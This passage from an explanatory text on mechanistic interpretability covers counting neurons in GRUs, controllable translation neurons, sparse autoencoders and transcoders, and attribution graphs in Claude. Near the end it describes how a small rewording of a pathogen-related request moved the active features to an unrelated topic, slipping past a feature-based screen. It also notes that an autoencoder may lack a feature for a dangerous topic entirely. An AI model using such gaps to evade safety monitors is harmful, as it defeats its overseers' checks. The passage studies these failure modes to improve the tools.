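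In 2026, McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs to copy letters, using hidden states of 64 numbers. The other experiments found only onion codes at that size, so their near-perfect approximations are compatible with a code that a linear probe would largely miss. If the GRUs use such a code, removing one direction from the state, as in amnesic probing, could damage the encoding of several positions at once.

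## Neurons, features and circuits: finding parts by changing them

McCoy and colleagues replaced "spy" with "astronaut" inside GPT-OSS to test a claim about how the model stores its input. Researchers use the same approach to find out what individual parts of a network do. They predict what a part does, change its value while the network runs, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

A successful test is stronger evidence when its prediction is more specific. Suppose a researcher claims that certain neurons store the word "love", and the model stops producing "love" when she sets them to zero. She may be right, or she may just have broken the model. If she claims instead that some neurons count the steps until "love" is due, then setting them back by two steps should make the word appear exactly two steps late, which random damage would hardly ever do.

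### How a GRU counts down to a word

Lee and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their GRU encoder and decoder, which puts a given word at a given position in its output. The model did this correctly 98.5% of the time on one of its two data sets and 98.1% on the other. They searched for the responsible neurons in three stages:

1. They trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden states that lead to a certain word from those that don't. If it was more than 95% accurate, they repeatedly removed the neurons it needed least, which left a set of candidates.
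2. They used integrated gradients to score how much each candidate contributed to the word's probability, and discarded those with low scores.
3. They changed the values of the remaining neurons and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

The first stage alone would not be enough, because the classifier is a probe and may find information that the model never uses.

The analysis covered the 50 most common words and positions 1 to 13. For each word, Lee and colleagues found four groups of neurons, which can overlap:

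| Group | Share of neurons | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storing | 15–25% | Keep almost the same values until one step before the word is due |
| Counting | About 20% | Rise or fall steadily at every step |
| Triggering | 15–25% | Change sharply one step before the word is due |
| Outputting | About 20% | Give the word the highest score when it is due |

The counting neurons work like a timer. When the encoder reads the target position, their values drop, and they drop further for later positions. They then climb at a roughly constant rate until they are high enough to set off the triggering neurons. With invented numbers, one such neuron might behave like this:

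| Target position | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | | | |
| 7 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In both rows, the neuron reaches 0.9 one step before the word is due. If a researcher resets the neuron in the second row from 0 to −0.6 at step 3, it will reach 0.9 at step 8 instead of step 6, and the word will appear two steps late. A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, so a neuron that climbs by 0.3 per step can count only about six steps. This fits Weiss and colleagues' finding that GRUs count only within a fixed range.

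The table shows how often the output matched each description:

| Change | Output counted | Lyrics | Books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storing neurons set to zero | Word still in the right place | 10.7% | 20.0% |
| Storing neurons given their values from the previous step | Word still in the right place | 87.9% | 83.3% |
| Counting neurons set back 1, 2 or 3 steps | Word late by the same number of steps | 99.9%, 99.9%, 99.3% | 99.5%, 99.3%, 98.9% |
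| Triggering neurons set to their final values 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps early | Word early by the same number of steps | 99.8%, 96.4%, 91.2%, 84.1% | 94.2%, 93.0%, 91.4%, 90.4% |

The results for the counting and triggering neurons are the most convincing because the researchers could make the word appear later or earlier by a chosen amount. Zeroing the storing neurons is a weaker test because zeroing as many as a quarter of a network's neurons could do damage regardless of what they store. The second row partly makes up for this by showing that the stored values are nearly interchangeable from one step to the next, as they should be if they hold a fixed piece of information.

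The test of the outputting neurons is partly circular. Accuracy fell to almost zero without them and stayed at 99.9% when only they remained. But Lee and colleagues had selected these neurons because they contributed most to the word's score, so removing them was bound to lower that score.

The triggering neurons act through the GRU's gates. For the word to appear suddenly, the outputting neurons must replace their old values, which requires a low $z_t$, the gate that preserves the old state. The stored word must also reach the candidate state, which requires a high $r_t$. For the word "i", leaving the triggering neurons out of the calculation raised the average $z_t$ of the outputting neurons from 0.067 to 0.410 and lowered the average $r_t$ of the storing neurons from 0.860 to 0.594. An outputting neuron's new value is a weighted average of its old value and the candidate, so the candidate's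 average weight fell from about 93% to 59%.

This is an unusually complete explanation of a behaviour in a sequence-to-sequence model, from the encoder's input to the output word. The behaviour was easier to explain because the task is precisely specified, like that of the date converter Strobelt and colleagues examined. The neuron analysis covers only the GRU. An LSTM learned the same task with 97.5% accuracy, but it may count differently because its cell state has no upper limit.

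### Neurons for length, tense and gender in translation

A translation model is not given its position in the output, but it still has to stop at about the right length. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) reports that Shi, Knight and Yuret found neurons that track length in translation models in 2016. Bau and colleagues found similar neurons. In their English-to-Spanish model, a word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variation in one encoder neuron and 88% in another.

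A model that tracks length can still assign a high probability to an empty translation. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, give two reasons. One is label smoothing, a common training technique that reserves a little probability for words other than the correct one. If this limits each correct word to a probability of 0.9, for example, a perfect translation of 20 words can have a probability of at most $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, while an empty translation, which is only the end token, can have a probability of up to 0.9. The other reason is that every training sentence ends with the same end token, whatever its length. This makes the token so common that the model gives it too much probability even at the start of a translation. Length neurons therefore can't fully explain why translations come out at the right length, because the search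 also has to avoid the empty output.

Bau and colleagues wanted to find important neurons without deciding in advance what to look for, so they assumed that useful neurons would emerge in several independently trained models. They trained 18 LSTM models with attention, three for each of five target languages and three that only reproduced English. They then ranked the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer by how strongly each correlated with its closest match in any other model. Setting the 50 highest-ranked neurons to zero in an English-to-Spanish model lowered its BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked ones lowered it by only 2 or 3.

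One neuron in an English-to-Arabic model tended to be positive for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative for past-tense verbs such as "published". It was also negative for "held", so it wasn't just detecting "-ed". But it was weakly positive for the nouns "videos" and "punishments", whose "-s" ending resembles that of a present-tense verb. Its correlation with neurons in the other translation models reached 0.69 in absolute value, compared with at most 0.33 in the models that only reproduced English, which makes sense because a model can copy a verb without encoding its tense.

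Bau and colleagues then tried to control translations by changing the neurons that best predicted a property of the output. Suppose a tense neuron averages −0.4 for past-tense words and 0.2 for present-tense ones. To turn a past-tense verb into a present-tense one, they would set the neuron to 0.2 at that word, or go further in the same direction, to 0.8 for example. They counted a success when the corresponding word in the translation had the desired property:

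| Intended change, English to Spanish | Neurons changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Singular or plural | 5 | 37% |
| Masculine or feminine | 5 | 21% |

Many of the failures were partly successful. Of 1,225 past-tense words, only 85 stayed in the past, while 311 lost their tense. The best setting lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points, so the model kept most of its ability to translate.

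The useful range can be narrow. For "The interested parties", raising a number neuron's activation to 0.125 changed the plural "Las partes interesadas" to the singular "La parte interesada". At 0.5 the output was "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but nonsense.

Bau and colleagues suggest that gender was the hardest property to control because the model spreads it over more neurons. Spanish grammar may also have contributed. A Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender, so to change the gender the model often has to find a synonym, as when it replaced the feminine "cuestiones" ("questions") with the masculine "temas" ("topics"). If there is no suitable synonym, adjusting a gender neuron can't produce a correct translation with the other gender.

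### From neurons to features

Even in these small recurrent models, a single word used a fifth of the network, and five neurons were not enough to control gender. Most neurons in large language models are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features instead, which are directions across many neurons.

The usual tool is a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the state from that list:

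$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\phi$ is ReLU or a similar function that sets low values to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping few features active. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

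An autoencoder can find the right features but underestimate them when they occur together. Suppose it has learned the correct direction for each of the three colours that shared two neurons in an earlier example. For red alone, the state is (1, 0), only the red feature is active, with a value of 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. For red and green together, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and both features have a value of 0.5. The reconstruction is 0.5 (1, 0) + 0.5 (−0.5, 0.87), or about (0.25, 0.43), which is only half the original.

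In October 2023, a paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* presented a sparse autoencoder that extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer Transformer. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state but doesn't explain how the network computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation itself. It receives the same input as an MLP, the small network that follows the attention heads in each layer, and learns to produce the same output using sparse features.

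Researchers usually can't check whether either tool finds the units a model really uses, because nobody knows what those units are. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer language model, trained on short children's stories, in which the units are known. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at a time, which forces them to specialize. For instance, one neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether it would be active on new text 86.6% of the time. For neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss, the predictions were correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

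Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the directions they found with the true ones. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average best match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. This is good evidence that transcoders recover a model's units better than autoencoders do. But 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The researchers had also given both tools the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

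They also trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense MLP combined about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons, which illustrates how misleading it can be to label single neurons. An ordinary model may be organized differently, though, since it doesn't learn by imitating a network with such specialized neurons.

### Tracing a circuit

A list of features doesn't show how they interact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the connections between features in Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature receives its input in one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

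They replaced the model's MLPs with this transcoder and called the result a replacement model. For each prompt, they fixed the attention weights at the original model's values. They also added error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these additions, the replacement model matches the original on that prompt, but no one can interpret the error nodes.

With the attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, write it as

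$$a = \sum_{s} f_s\, J_s\, g$$

where $f_s$ is the vector that the first feature adds to the output of layer $s$, $J_s$ describes how the fixed network passes that vector on, and $g$ is the direction that activates the second feature. Suppose that only one layer is involved, that $f$ is (1, 0.5) and $g$ is (2, 1), and that the network passes on 40% of the vector. The effect is then 0.4 × (2 + 0.5) = 1.

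These effects become the connections in an attribution graph, which links the input words to the output word through the active features. The full graph is too large to read, so Harrasse and colleagues keep only the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95%. Lindsey and colleagues also manually group features with similar meanings.

In one example, Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph suggests that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

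A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the features for naming a capital were largely unaffected. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Random damage would be unlikely to cause such a specific change, as with the delayed word in Lee and colleagues' GRU.

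### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets and found evidence that it plans ahead. They had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme, which a model that produces one word at a time could do.

In their example, the first line ends with "grab it" and Claude ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. To test whether these features matter, the researchers suppressed them and activated a feature for "green" instead. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break.

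This finding bears on the story generators discussed earlier, which seemed to string words together without a plan. A language model can evidently prepare a word well before it appears, much as the storing neurons do in Lee and colleagues' GRU. But the GRU received the word and its position as input, while Claude selected candidates itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, either Claude didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the method can't distinguish these cases. A couplet is also far shorter than a story, so the result doesn't show that a model can plan a plot.

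### Features shared across languages

A large language model has no encoder to separate the source language from the target language, so it could use different circuits for each language or convert every language into a common form. Lindsey and colleagues' study supports the second possibility for Claude. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) summarizes their finding that Claude uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

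Harrasse and colleagues examined this in models whose training data they controlled. They trained GPT-2-style models with 12 layers on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They measured how evenly each transcoder feature is active across the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. A feature that responds only to German scores 0, one that responds equally to German and French scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

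The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This happened with every mix of languages, and even in a model trained without English. The models therefore seem to represent different languages in a shared form in the middle layers, whether or not English is the main language. A smaller model with four layers didn't show the pattern, so depth may be necessary.

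A few features in the last layers seem to determine the output language. Some of them are active on more than half of the tokens in their language. Harrasse and colleagues set the features for one language to zero and added those for another, using values from a translated prompt. This moved the correct word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but usually not to first place without further changes. The features clearly influence the choice of language, but the researchers' conclusion that changing them reliably shifts the output language is somewhat too strong.

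The circuits also suggest why the models did worse in Arabic. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it was trained on equal amounts of text in each language, so the first few layers had to reassemble words before doing anything else. When the researchers trained the model further on a language it handled less well, the model's features changed most in the last layers, which suggests that the shared middle layers were not the main problem.

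This three-part structure resembles an encoder, a common representation and a decoder, but the models were continuing sentences rather than translating them. The models were also small. The largest, Llama 3.2 1B, has about a billion parameters, and a large model might translate between two related languages more directly.

### Unnatural values and competing explanations

Interventions can put a network into states it would never reach on its own. Every number in an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, but to change the tense of one sentence, Bau and colleagues set a neuron to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. This shows that the neuron can affect tense when pushed far enough, but it may contribute little at normal values. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than setting them to zero.

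If a neuron normally varies between 0.6 and 0.8, setting it to zero removes its information but also gives the next layer an input it doesn't normally receive. Kadem and Zheng describe a common alternative, replacing the value with its average over a data set. This helps, but a combination of averages may also be unusual. Copying values from another step or run is safer, because the model can produce them on its own. Lee and colleagues set the counting neurons back by copying their values from earlier steps, which is another reason to trust that result.

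Several parts of a network may also do the same job, like the two words in "deux chats". Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95% of that probability with all other neurons switched off. But with only those 11 switched off, "eat" kept a fifth of its original probability, so the circuit was almost sufficient for the prediction but not entirely necessary. Someone who found only the other neurons could have proposed a different, weaker circuit for the same word.

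Attention heads can also be redundant. Kadem and Zheng describe studies that removed most of a Transformer's heads without a drastic loss of performance, and note that later parts of the model can compensate for a missing head.

The choice of features is another source of ambiguity. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites work reporting that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features. It also cites a finding that autoencoders receive similar interpretability scores whether they are trained on trained networks or on random, untrained ones. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the feature or uses it.

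Some checks on attribution graphs can't fail, because Lindsey and colleagues change features up to a chosen layer and hold everything before that layer at fixed values, so the direct effects there match the graph by design. They acknowledge this and consider the effect on Claude's output the most important evidence. The swap from Austin to Sacramento meets that stricter standard. But the published cases are ones where the method worked, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

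### Limits on the error of a replacement network

Error nodes correct a replacement model on one prompt, but the correction doesn't carry over to other prompts. Ladner and Althoff therefore asked how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can deviate from the original model when someone rephrases the input.

They first compared the 20 most active features before and after rephrasing. Their measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If 10 of the 20 features stay the same, the index is 10/30, or about 0.33. These are some of their results for adversarial rephrasings, averaged over layers:

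| Model | Tool | One word replaced by a synonym | Sentence rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

In one example, the original sentence activated features about cultivating a pathogen. After a minor wording change, the strongest features were about workplace culture. Anyone using these features to screen for dangerous requests would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

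The underlying model may itself process the two sentences differently, so these changes don't necessarily come from errors in the autoencoder or transcoder. The model's predicted next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym replacements. Dictionary synonyms also don't always preserve a sentence's meaning, so some features should change.

To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff measured the tool's error directly. They call a sparse autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model on a set of states $\mathcal{H}$ if

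$$\max_i \big|h_i - \text{SAE}(h)_i\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}$$

Here $h_i$ is one number in the state, so no number in the reconstruction may be off by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, the same condition applies to the difference between its output and the MLP's. $\mathcal{H}$ is a continuous set with infinitely many states, so testing examples can't prove that the condition holds for all of them. A verifier calculates limits on the error for the whole set at once.

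The verifier proves an upper bound on the error, and adversarial attacks give a lower bound by finding actual states with at least that error. The smallest $\delta$ that holds lies between the two. For the GPT-2 autoencoder in layer 1, the upper bound was typically below 1, which is not very reassuring because rephrasing changed the model's own states by similar amounts. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the increase can't be due only to the verifier overestimating the error. Ladner and Althoff consider the error there arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

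The paper's title is more pessimistic than its proofs justify. The proofs put an upper limit on how bad a tool can be, while the evidence that the tools are bad comes from the attacks. The problem is also partly fixable. When the researchers retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's error estimate as part of the loss, the proven limit fell by about 90%, and fewer features were active at a time. But they could still guarantee survival under rephrasing for only two or three of the 20 strongest features, which they attribute to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording.

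The guarantees also depend on how the researchers constructed $\mathcal{H}$. A full proof would start with all the rephrasings of a sentence and follow them through every layer, but current verifiers can't handle a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff instead ran a sample of rephrasings through the model, collected the states in each layer, and included every weighted average of those states. The resulting set may include states that no sentence produces, and it may miss some that real rephrasings produce. For the layer 6 autoencoder, the set was about five times too small to connect the proof for one layer to the next. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-2, and the proofs don't yet cover cross-layer transcoders like the one Lindsey and colleagues used.

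A small reconstruction error would not guarantee a correct explanation. The error measures only how closely the autoencoder reproduces a set of numbers, so it could be small even if every feature had the wrong label. An autoencoder with too few features could also lack one for a dangerous topic, and someone monitoring its features would have no sign that the model was representing that topic.
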